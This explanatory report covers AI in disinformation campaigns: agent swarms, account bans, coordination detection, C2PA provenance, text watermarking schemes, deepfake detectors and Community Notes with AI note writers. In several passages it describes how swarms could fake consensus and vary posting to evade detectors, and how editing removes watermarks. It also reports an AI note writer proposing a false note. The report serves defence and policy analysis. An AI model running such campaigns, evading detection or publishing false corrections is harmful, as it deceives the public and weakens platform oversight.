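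The ratings measure spread rather than persuasion, and they cover only operations that OpenAI caught using its models. CopyCop could spread a story to millions of people from its own servers without appearing in these reports.

### The European count

The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, made a wider count in its fourth report on foreign information manipulation. It recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them (27%), compared with 41 incidents involving AI in 2024. An incident is a deceptive action by one or more foreign operators, which may include many posts on several platforms. The EEAS counted incidents in which AI wrote text, cloned a voice, made a picture, translated material or helped to distribute it. The 27% is therefore the share of incidents in which analysts saw some use of AI, and the share of false content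 that AI produced could be much lower or higher.

EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. EEAS does not monitor every region or language, and it warns that its sample may not be representative. About 88% of the individual items came from X, partly because X gave researchers easier access to data than most large platforms did. Like the deepfake counts of 2024, the 27% depends on what analysts notice and how hard they look for AI.

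EEAS found that much of the AI material was poor and attracted little engagement from real users. It cites Storm-1516's AI videos, which it says ordinary viewers could easily see were fake. But Recorded Future says that the network's targeted stories regularly attract a lot of genuine engagement. The company sells intelligence about such threats, so it has some reason to stress them. Still, the two findings are compatible, because EEAS was describing AI videos, while Recorded Future was describing all the stories that the network's influencers promote. A network that publishes constantly can also have an occasional success, like the yacht story, even if it fails most of the time.

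### Campaigns run by AI agents

In all these operations, people chose the targets and managed the work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan, remember and act with little supervision, for example by running a social media account. Twenty-two researchers warned in *Science* in January 2026 that groups of these agents could take over much of the propagandists' work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

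The warning is that, besides producing more posts, a swarm could map a social network, join its communities and spend months earning trust there. Its members could test many versions of a message and share the most successful ones with each other. Above all, they could make an opinion look widely shared. A reader has some reason to take it seriously when 50 neighbours independently say that a local election official is dishonest. If one operator controls all 50 accounts, they provide no more evidence than a single account would, but the reader cannot tell.

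Schroeder, Cha and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human staff. But if the campaign failed because it reached mainly committed partisans, faster production would not help much. AI agents would also have to persuade ordinary users to accept them as community members, and the fake accounts in OpenAI's reports rarely even got replies. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues themselves describe the harms they warn of as conditional, depending partly on how platforms are designed.

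So far the evidence for swarms comes from tests. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) used a simulated social network, in which some agents played propagandists and others ordinary users, to study how coordination arose. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reports that agents in such work can reproduce the patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. *IO Factory* (2026) presents a tool for designing simulated campaigns and varying them one feature at a time. These experiments show that agents can coordinate, but they cannot show that people would believe the agents, because the audience also consists of language models.

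*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which small open models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of different characters, and software then evaluated the messages. This made the writing faster and cheaper, but a real campaign also needs accounts that platforms do not close and followers who read the messages.

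The same paper separates four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate, as DCWeekly did. At the second, people still direct groups of invented characters. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The operations that OpenAI and Recorded Future describe fit the first two levels. As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with AI producing drafts and people providing local knowledge, strategy and trusted accounts.

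Companies that sell propaganda could bring such tools to customers who lack the skill to build them. STOIC was a commercial firm, and OpenAI thought the Iranian operation of 2026 resembled a campaign for hire. But neither case shows a company selling a campaign that agents ran by themselves.

### Bans, shared reports and behavioural detection

Account bans can interrupt an operation. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off a network that wrote mainly about Azerbaijan and its neighbours, and the social media accounts it had linked to the network then posted nothing during the European, British and French elections. The operators may have had other accounts that OpenAI had not found. OpenAI stopped STOIC's comments on the Indian election less than 24 hours after they began. But getting back in is not always difficult. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the people behind the Social Research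 Center used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach them.

Open models are a more serious limit on what bans can achieve. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can examine every request and close the account that sent it. Anyone who has downloaded Llama 3 can run it on a private server, where Meta never sees the requests, has no account to close and cannot recall the copies. Meta can train the original model to refuse to write propaganda, but anyone with the file can undo that training and share the result. CopyCop apparently moved from OpenAI's software to its own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped to fund. The move fits Musser's estimate that switching to a free model costs a propagandist little.

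Bans may still push operators towards models that make more mistakes. They can also deprive investigators of information, because an operator with a private model leaves no record of its use with an AI company. OpenAI concluded that the Russian group controlled the Social Research Center partly because its members had used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing.

Sharing threat reports helps investigators combine their evidence. In August 2024 Microsoft published a report exposing a set of websites that it linked to an Iranian operation. OpenAI used the report to find related ChatGPT accounts, which led it to posts on X and on an Instagram account. Meta then connected that Instagram account to an Iranian campaign that had targeted Scotland in 2021. No one had publicly linked the two campaigns before.

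Publicity alone has not stopped the more determined operators. CopyCop, for example, grew even after it was repeatedly exposed. Investigators can also find operators through technical traces. The 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans shared a registration date and almost certainly a server, so investigators could connect them no matter how original their articles were. In March 2026, EEAS proposed that governments use sanctions, regulation and police action against the intermediaries and service providers that operations depend on. This could also affect operators who run their own models, since they still need somewhere to host their websites.

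Detectors of coordinated behaviour look for accounts that act too much alike to be independent. Suppose that two accounts each share ten links a day, out of 1,000 in circulation. If both chose at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of having any link in common, and less than a one in a quadrillion chance of having eight. But real people do not choose at random, and two supporters of the same party might easily share eight of the same links on the day of a scandal. A detector therefore has to compare suspicious accounts with genuine users who have similar interests, and if its threshold for similarity is too low, it will flag real activists.

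Agents could exploit this by posting different links at different times, so that any two looked no more alike than two real supporters. They would still have to promote the same story, which would leave a signal to detect, though a weaker one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for such patterns and let outsiders audit the results. They aim to make running a swarm more expensive and more likely to fail, but do not expect to stop every one. They also doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in advertising.

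Recorded Future found that two influencers spreading CopyCop's stories in 2025 had posted the same text, word for word, within 20 minutes of each other. Software can easily spot such copying, but a platform cannot close the accounts as fake if they belong to real people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that a shortage of data in many African languages makes models write less convincingly in them, which hinders automated propaganda, but also weakens the software meant to detect it. A propagandist can hire a local speaker to correct the text, but a platform would need moderators in every language its users write in.

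## From 2024: watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

Signs of coordination can expose a network of accounts, but they do not help someone trace the origin of a single picture or article. In Munich the companies had promised to work on marking AI content, and two kinds of mark have since come into wide use. Signed metadata is a record of a file's history attached to the file. A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the picture, sound or text. For material without either, detectors estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. None of these tools checks whether content is true, so a genuine photograph with a false caption could pass them all.

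### Signed metadata

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The public name for its records is Content Credentials. Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. As C2PA explains, the process then has four steps:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in one common version, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different number.
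2. The camera writes a record containing the hash and some statements about the picture, such as the date, the device and any use of AI.
3. It signs the record with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. Later, a reader's software hashes the picture again, compares the result with the hash in the record, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

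If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches, and if they alter the record, the signature is no longer valid. They could sign a new record with their own key, but they would not be on the list of trusted signers. When the newspaper crops the picture, a compatible editing program adds another signed record, so the file builds up a history. A picture assembled from several others carries the history of each.

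A valid signature proves that a particular signer vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the record or the picture since. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification therefore bases trust on the signer's identity. The signer is often a product or a company rather than a person, because the core standard leaves out photographers' identities to protect their privacy. Extensions can add them, which is useful to a news agency but dangerous for an activist filming the police.

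The signature does not prove that the content is true. A photographer can stage a scene, and a propaganda outlet can sign its own video. Loth and colleagues report that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls this the "validity gap". The record can still help with some cheapfakes. If a picture of an old flood reappears as news, readers who can see its record will find a date that contradicts the new caption.

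The signature is also only as trustworthy as the device that made it. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft team concludes that ordinary cameras and recorders working offline cannot give high-confidence results. The team wants manufacturers to protect the signing process in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware. Version 2.3 of the standard lets a device's certificate show how secure the device is. According to C2PA, that version also extended the records to live video and plain text documents.

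*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specifications published in April, is harsher. It calls C2PA promising but warns against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, because it could mislead users and platforms. Microsoft's own researchers also warn against overconfidence, even though the company has an interest in the standard's success. They propose showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic investigators.

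### What happens to metadata on the platforms

Metadata is stored alongside the picture in the file, so it is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes. Most people who do these things aren't trying to hide anything. Some social media sites also remove metadata from uploaded files, as Young and colleagues note. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything, and C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without one.

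In 2025, The Washington Post and Indicator, a publication about online deception, each posted AI-generated material to major platforms to test what viewers would see. In both tests, most of the posts had no visible AI label. Even when a generator attaches a complete and accurate record of a file's origin, viewers may not see it, because the platform decides whether to keep the record and whether to show it.

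Young and colleagues found in January 2026 that platforms still displayed these records inconsistently. They want platforms to show a valid record by default, indicate which part of a picture someone has edited, and let users download the full history. Smartphones now routinely use AI to improve ordinary photographs, so a label that doesn't distinguish a sharpened face from an invented crowd would be accurate but of little use. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 examined whether labels change what people believe.

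The companies face little outside pressure to do better. In August 2026 Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, said that the website with the Munich accord seemed to have disappeared. He also knew of no recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping their promises, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

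### How a text watermark works

A watermark is harder to lose than signed metadata because it is part of the content and is usually copied along with it. Text is difficult to watermark because software cannot change a word slightly, as it can the brightness of a pixel. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and picks among them at random, and text watermarks usually rely on that random choice.

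*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple watermark. Before each word, the software uses the previous word to set a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The same previous word always produces the same division. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green word before the model picks the next word.

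With δ = 2, the odds of a green word against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" were equally likely and only "grey" is green, the model now picks "grey" over "overcast" 88% of the time. But after "Barack", "Obama" is so probable that boosting other words hardly matters. The model still gets the name right, but predictable passages like this carry little watermark signal.

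To test a text, software reconstructs the lists and counts the green words. It does not need the model, only the rule that produced the lists. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. (Strictly, the scheme counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

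In a 200-word text with γ = 0.5, a writer who knew nothing about the lists would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 gives z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. But a 50-word post with the same proportion of green words, 65%, would have a z of only 2.1, and many social media posts are even shorter.

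In their own test, the researchers had a small open model continue news articles for 200 tokens. The marked passages contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them exceeded the threshold. The test mainly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reproducing a human-written text almost exactly.

Even at a rate of 3 in 100,000, a large platform that tested 100 million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. Repetition can also produce false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 40 times gets 40 green words from one coincidence. Counting each repeated phrase only once avoids this problem.

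### SynthID and its relatives

The green list also distorts the model's choices. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%. "Grey" comes up 98.5% of the time when it is the only green word of the two, and 55% of the time when only "overcast" is green. That averages 77% rather than 90%, so the less suitable word appears too often.

Google's SynthID-Text avoids this by running a tournament to choose each word. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with eight candidates drawn from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. A secret key and the preceding four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties. The model writes the word left after three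 rounds. To test a text, software with the key calculates the scores of its words and averages them. Marked text tends to score higher than chance.

In a single round with two entrants, "grey" would win 99% of the time when the key favours it and 81% when the key favours "overcast". These average to exactly 90%, the model's normal rate, so word frequencies across many responses look normal to a reader, but someone with the key can find the pattern. Google tried the method on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, and users' ratings showed no loss of quality.

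Like the green list, this watermark is weaker on short or predictable text. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Better models may therefore offer fewer word choices in which to embed the watermark.

Google launched SynthID for images in August 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024, according to PPC Land. SynthID embeds a watermark in the pixels of an image or the sound wave of an audio clip. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. That month OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images, alongside C2PA metadata, and in July it did the same for audio.

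Text watermarks spread in the second half of 2026, when European law began to require machine-readable marks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the version of SynthID-Text that the company applies worldwide to text from new Claude models. OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, and announced in October that it would add the mark to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union over the following weeks, while business customers elsewhere could switch it on. The French company Mistral published another method on 2 December.

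OpenAI's watermark detector is less reliable on short or edited text. With a target of 1% false positives, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages, 66% after synonyms had replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they had replaced a quarter.

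Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% with 0.1% false positives, but the two methods were tested on different texts, so these figures don't show which is better. For misinformation, the effect of editing matters more than the difference between the methods. Propaganda often passes through translators, rewriters and people who copy only a paragraph, and any of them can unintentionally weaken the watermark.

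### Why one company's tool cannot read another's mark

Detecting a SynthID-Text watermark requires the key that produced it. Claude and Gemini use versions of the same method with different keys, so Anthropic's and Google's software cannot detect each other's watermarks. The companies could publish their keys, but that would help people remove the watermarks or add them to text the models did not generate. Even a checker that keeps the key secret reveals some information with each result, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before any company opens one to the public.

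As a result, few people can check text at all. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer a way to test for its watermark, but Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for it in late November. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its text detector.

Pictures are easier to check, but companies still have separate tools. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes Google's check for images made or edited with its own AI. OpenAI's public checker covered only OpenAI's content when it opened in May 2026. Someone with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several tools. A negative result from one doesn't rule out even that company's own generator, because the mark may have been damaged. For this reason, OpenAI's checker gives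 no verdict when it finds nothing.

The European Commission (2026) used five criteria in a study of text-marking methods. One was interoperability, meaning that a single way of detecting marks would work whichever company had made the text. Signed metadata already comes close to this for pictures because any compatible program can read it, but it is easier to lose than a watermark. Young and colleagues propose combining the two by putting an identifier in the watermark that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so that software can recover the metadata if it disappears.

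They are less hopeful about fingerprinting, which stores a short description of each generated picture in a database and looks for similar ones later. It adds nothing to the file that someone could remove, but similar pictures can produce false matches, and costs rise as the database grows. They would use it only for manual investigations of serious cases.

### What the marks miss

A text watermark shows that a particular model chose many of the words, which has little to do with whether they are true. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word, while a lightly proofread text may carry too little of it to detect. So a refugee organisation that uses Claude to translate truthful testimony will publish marked text, while a propagandist who writes a lie without AI will not. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*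 (2026) raises a similar worry about press officers who use Claude to tidy up releases they wrote themselves.

Marks also work only if whoever runs the generator adds them. People who run open models control the software that would add a watermark or sign a file, so a covert operation can leave out both. CopyCop, which apparently runs its own model, would have no reason to include them. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated groups, including governments, to be able to defeat every kind of mark.

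Marks are therefore most useful for identifying material from people who use commercial tools and do not try to hide it. That group probably includes many of the people who made Britain's viral fakes in 2024 as jokes. If a mark survived reposting, later viewers could recognise the joke.

People could also use the marks to discredit genuine material. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for attempts to make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. This confusion would add to the liar's dividend. The best protection is a signature added when a genuine recording is captured, but few recordings have one. If the public came to distrust everything unsigned, witnesses with cheap phones would be affected most.

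### Detectors

Detectors are needed for content that carries no readable watermark or signed metadata. A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and AI-made examples to tell them apart. It gives each item a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be for the item to count as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items.

Loth and colleagues cite a 2026 detector that reached 98.76% accuracy in laboratory tests on benchmarks such as FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos. It looks for small mismatches between parts of a recording, such as lips that move slightly out of time with the speech. Older detectors looked for blurred edges around a face or a robotic voice, but these clues have become less useful as generators have improved.

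A detector that scores high on a familiar test set may still miss a new fake on a messaging app. Detectors that had done well on older collections did much worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark made from deepfakes that had circulated online that year. Its deepfakes came from newer generators, and material that has circulated online has usually been compressed, cropped or recorded from another screen.

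Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own image and video detectors could reach about 95% accuracy, but only on known generators and when nobody has tried to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets, meaning that more than three in ten of the images they flagged were real. In other work, deliberate attacks cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 30%. Training a detector on examples of such attacks can help. In one of Microsoft's experiments, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 41% to 2%, though future attacks may differ from those in the training examples.

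AI-generated audio is especially hard to detect because voices vary so much with language, accent, age and recording quality. This is a serious gap because the fake Biden call and the Slovak clip were both audio. Pictures in which AI has changed only one region are also harder to detect than wholly generated ones. Dathathri and colleagues note that text detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of writing and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Many people who write in English about foreign conflicts are non-native speakers.

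Unaided people are not a reliable alternative. In pooled results from many experiments, they were only slightly better than chance at telling deepfakes from real material. The experiments usually remove context people would ordinarily have, such as who posted a video and whether any news outlet confirms it. The results are therefore a good reason to stop advising people to count fingers in images, but weaker evidence of how often people are fooled in practice.

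### Base rates

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of the items on a platform are AI-made, and a detector catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are AI-made, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine items, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged items are AI-made.

The same detector's flags would be right far more often where fakes are common. If half of the 10,000 items were AI-made, it would flag 4,750 of them and 250 genuine ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. A fact-checker examining clips that readers have already reported as suspicious may face a similar mix. A platform scanning every upload is probably closer to the first example, at least for deceptive fakes. If only 1% of items were AI-made, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from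 5% to about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right.

The same arithmetic applies to watermark tests. If 1% of long passages carried OpenAI's watermark, and a test detected 95% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about half of its positive results would be wrong. The stricter threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used would avoid nearly all of those errors but miss more short or edited texts. OpenAI said it kept the text detector off the public web because of the risk of both kinds of error.

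A flag with a 16% chance of being right is still useful for deciding what to examine next, but it would be a poor basis for deleting a post automatically or accusing its author. In the first example, an investigator who checked only the 590 flagged items would find 95 of the 100 fakes with about 6% of the work of checking everything. Young and colleagues also point out that as detectors improve, their remaining mistakes do more damage because people trust them more. The researchers would give access mainly to trusted partners, limit the number of queries, and withhold the exact scores because those scores could help an attacker learn to avoid detection.

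## From January 2025: less professional fact-checking, more user-written notes

A watermark or a detector can help establish where a picture came from, but someone still has to find out whether the claim attached to it is true. Meta had paid professional fact-checkers to do this on Facebook and Instagram since December 2016. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the company announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes from users instead. Over the following months, the federal government closed or shrank several offices that tracked foreign propaganda.

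### What Meta ended

PolitiFact, one of the American partners, describes how the old programme worked. Meta pointed out suspicious posts to independent organisations, which chose what to check, did their own reporting and rated the claims. Meta then showed posts rated "false" to fewer people and notified users who had shared them. Its software also applied the same rating to copies. Meta did not let fact-checkers flag politicians' posts.

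Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the system had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram* (Hammer, 2025). When Trump was asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats, he said "Probably", OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) reports.

Fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts, while Meta chose the penalties. Conservatives had long complained that fact-checkers mostly flagged their side's posts. OPB points to research showing that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims. If so, even-handed checkers would also have flagged them more often. But researchers have never had the platform data to settle whether the programme was biased. The word "censorship" describes the penalty of reduced reach better than it describes the labels, and Meta could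 have dropped that penalty and kept the fact-checkers.

### The federal cuts

The new administration made a similar charge against the government's own work. Congress had already let the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, expire in December 2024. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced it, saying it had cost more than $50 million a year and had helped silence Americans. In February the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems, had put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. It then stopped funding a centre through which election offices shared warnings of attacks. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40% and scale back its Foreign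 Malign Influence Center, which she called redundant.

The charge had some basis. In 2020 CISA forwarded election officials' complaints about false posts to the platforms, though it stopped doing so before the 2022 midterms. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. That year the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over such contacts without ruling on whether they were lawful, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the harm they complained of.

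Critics of the cuts answered that these offices mostly watched foreign governments. One case from October 2024 supports them. A video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. About a day later, the FBI, CISA and the Director's office jointly announced that Russians had made the video. Companies such as OpenAI and Recorded Future still publish their own investigations, but they do not have access to secret intelligence.

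### How an algorithm chooses the notes

Meta took its replacement from X, which had tested user-written notes since January 2021, when it was still Twitter. Contributors propose a short note, usually with a source, and other contributors rate it as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1). With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide what everyone saw. X instead uses what researchers call a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. As *Community Notes by X* explains, it treats each rating as the sum of four terms:

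predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- **μ** is the general level of all ratings on the platform.
- **i_u** is the generosity of rater u, who may tend to like or dislike notes in general.
- **i_n** is the helpfulness of note n once the other terms have been allowed for.
- **f_u·f_n** is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant. It is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

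The software receives no labels for who is on the left or the right. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions come close to the ratings people gave. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting viewpoints track politics closely, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. A note becomes visible when its i_n reaches about 0.40, the basic threshold in X's published guide, and the note passes some further checks.

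Suppose that μ is 0.2, every rater is of average generosity (i_u = 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Eighty left-leaning raters all call a note helpful, and twenty right-leaning raters all call it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.8. To predict a 1 from the left and a 0 from the right, the software needs

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0,

which give i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5. The note stays hidden. A second note has a lower average, 0.7, but it is the same on both sides. Viewpoint explains nothing here, so f_n is 0, i_n is 0.5 and the note appears.

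If the right had not rated the first note, many combinations of i_n and f_n would fit the left's ratings equally well. The real algorithm therefore penalizes values far from zero, with a penalty five times heavier for i_n than for f_n. In this case, it would attribute most of the left's high ratings to slant and set i_n at only about 0.13. The penalty also keeps i_n low for notes with few ratings, because they do not have enough data to outweigh it.

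The drawback of this design is that either side can block an accurate note by refusing to agree with it. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls this a partisan veto. Some people try to use it deliberately. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner asked them to rate down a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note had become visible about three hours after it was proposed, and it was hidden again roughly a day after the appeal. The timing does not prove that the subscribers did it, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another.

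### How well notes work

A 2024 study of visible notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, along with the main studies of how notes affect the spread of a post. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that owns X, but the studies they cite are by outside academics or joint teams.

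Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of posts that had no visible note but had spread in much the same way until the note appeared. They used this method because they could not assign notes at random. They estimated that a note cut further reposts by 46%. Chuai and colleagues, using a different method, estimated that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and found that a note roughly doubled the odds of the poster deleting the post.

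The 46% cut applies only to reposts made after the note appears. If a post would have had 1,000 reposts, and the note arrives after the first 750, a 46% cut in the remaining 250 prevents 115, or 11.5% of the total. Slaughter and colleagues estimated a reduction of between 11% and 12% over the whole life of a post.

Delay is therefore the programme's most serious practical weakness. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, examined nearly 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Half of the notes that received a verdict took more than about six hours to get one, and a tenth took almost two days. These figures exclude the time before someone proposed the note, when the post was already spreading.

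Of every 100 notes that people wrote, about 9 appeared, 4 were rejected as unhelpful, 80 were still waiting for enough ratings or enough agreement, and the rest had not yet entered the scoring system. Only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics appeared, a low rate that is expected under a rule that requires opponents to agree. These figures do not measure how many false posts the system misses, because many of the hidden notes may deserve to stay hidden.

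### Notes drafted by AI

With more writers, there could be more notes, and they could appear sooner. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), written partly by X staff, proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

Anyone can build an AI note writer. It receives a feed of posts that users have asked to have checked or have questioned in other ways, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether they are true. It researches a post and proposes a note, which raters see labelled as AI-written. To gain entry, the program must submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automatic test for abuse. Another model estimates whether the notes address the claim without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish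 and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues counted them.

After that, a writer's daily allowance depends on its record. X subtracts the writer's unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and divides the result by its total number of notes, leaving out those that hardly anyone has rated. A writer with 14 helpful notes, 4 unhelpful ones and 82 undecided scores 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A score of 20% allows 500.

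X runs the largest AI writer, called the Community Writer. It first estimates which posts are likely to earn a visible note, then has two versions of Grok research them and draft up to three notes each. Other models discard weak drafts. Once a note is proposed, the software checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw it after as few as three ratings if it seems bound to fail. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, while using only 22% of the ratings. X as a whole showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

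R Street Institute found that AI notes appeared twice as often as human ones (18.0% against 8.9%). This is a weak comparison of quality because the AI writers received posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about anything. In a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources and less often called them argumentative.

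Even so, a smaller share of Li and Bakker's AI notes appeared (13%, against 18% of human-written notes). At the time, X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes came later and collected fewer ratings. The Community Writer has since avoided much of this delay by using larger feeds, which include posts that fewer users have flagged.

AI writers are worse at judging when a post doesn't need a note. In Li and Bakker's test, raters called the note unnecessary in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The software tended to take jokes and opinions literally. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

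AI-generated pictures are another weak point. AI writers classify 39% of the posts they annotate as containing manipulated media, against 13% for human writers. These figures measure how often the writers make the accusation, not how often they are right, though R Street takes them as a sign that AI is naturally better at spotting fakes. On posts about AI-generated content, Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for their writer, which had no access to reverse image search or to watermark checks such as SynthID. The Community Writer labels a picture as out of context only if a cited source contains an exact match. That rule suits an old photograph with a new caption, but not a newly generated image, which has no original to match.

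A false note can also do damage before anyone has rated it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the programme's top contributors, proposed a false note about one of the "No Kings" protests against Trump. People spread a screenshot of the note while it was still awaiting ratings. Human raters could not have prevented this, because contributors have to see a note before they can rate it.

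The larger worry is that so few accounts write so many of the notes. According to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes, but they were hundreds of separate people. An error or slant in one widely used model could now affect a large part of what users see, and the bridging algorithm would catch it only if raters on one side noticed. The Community Writer is also trained on past ratings, which rewards notes that people across the spectrum like. Such notes are often accurate, but a claim that both sides wrongly believe would pass.

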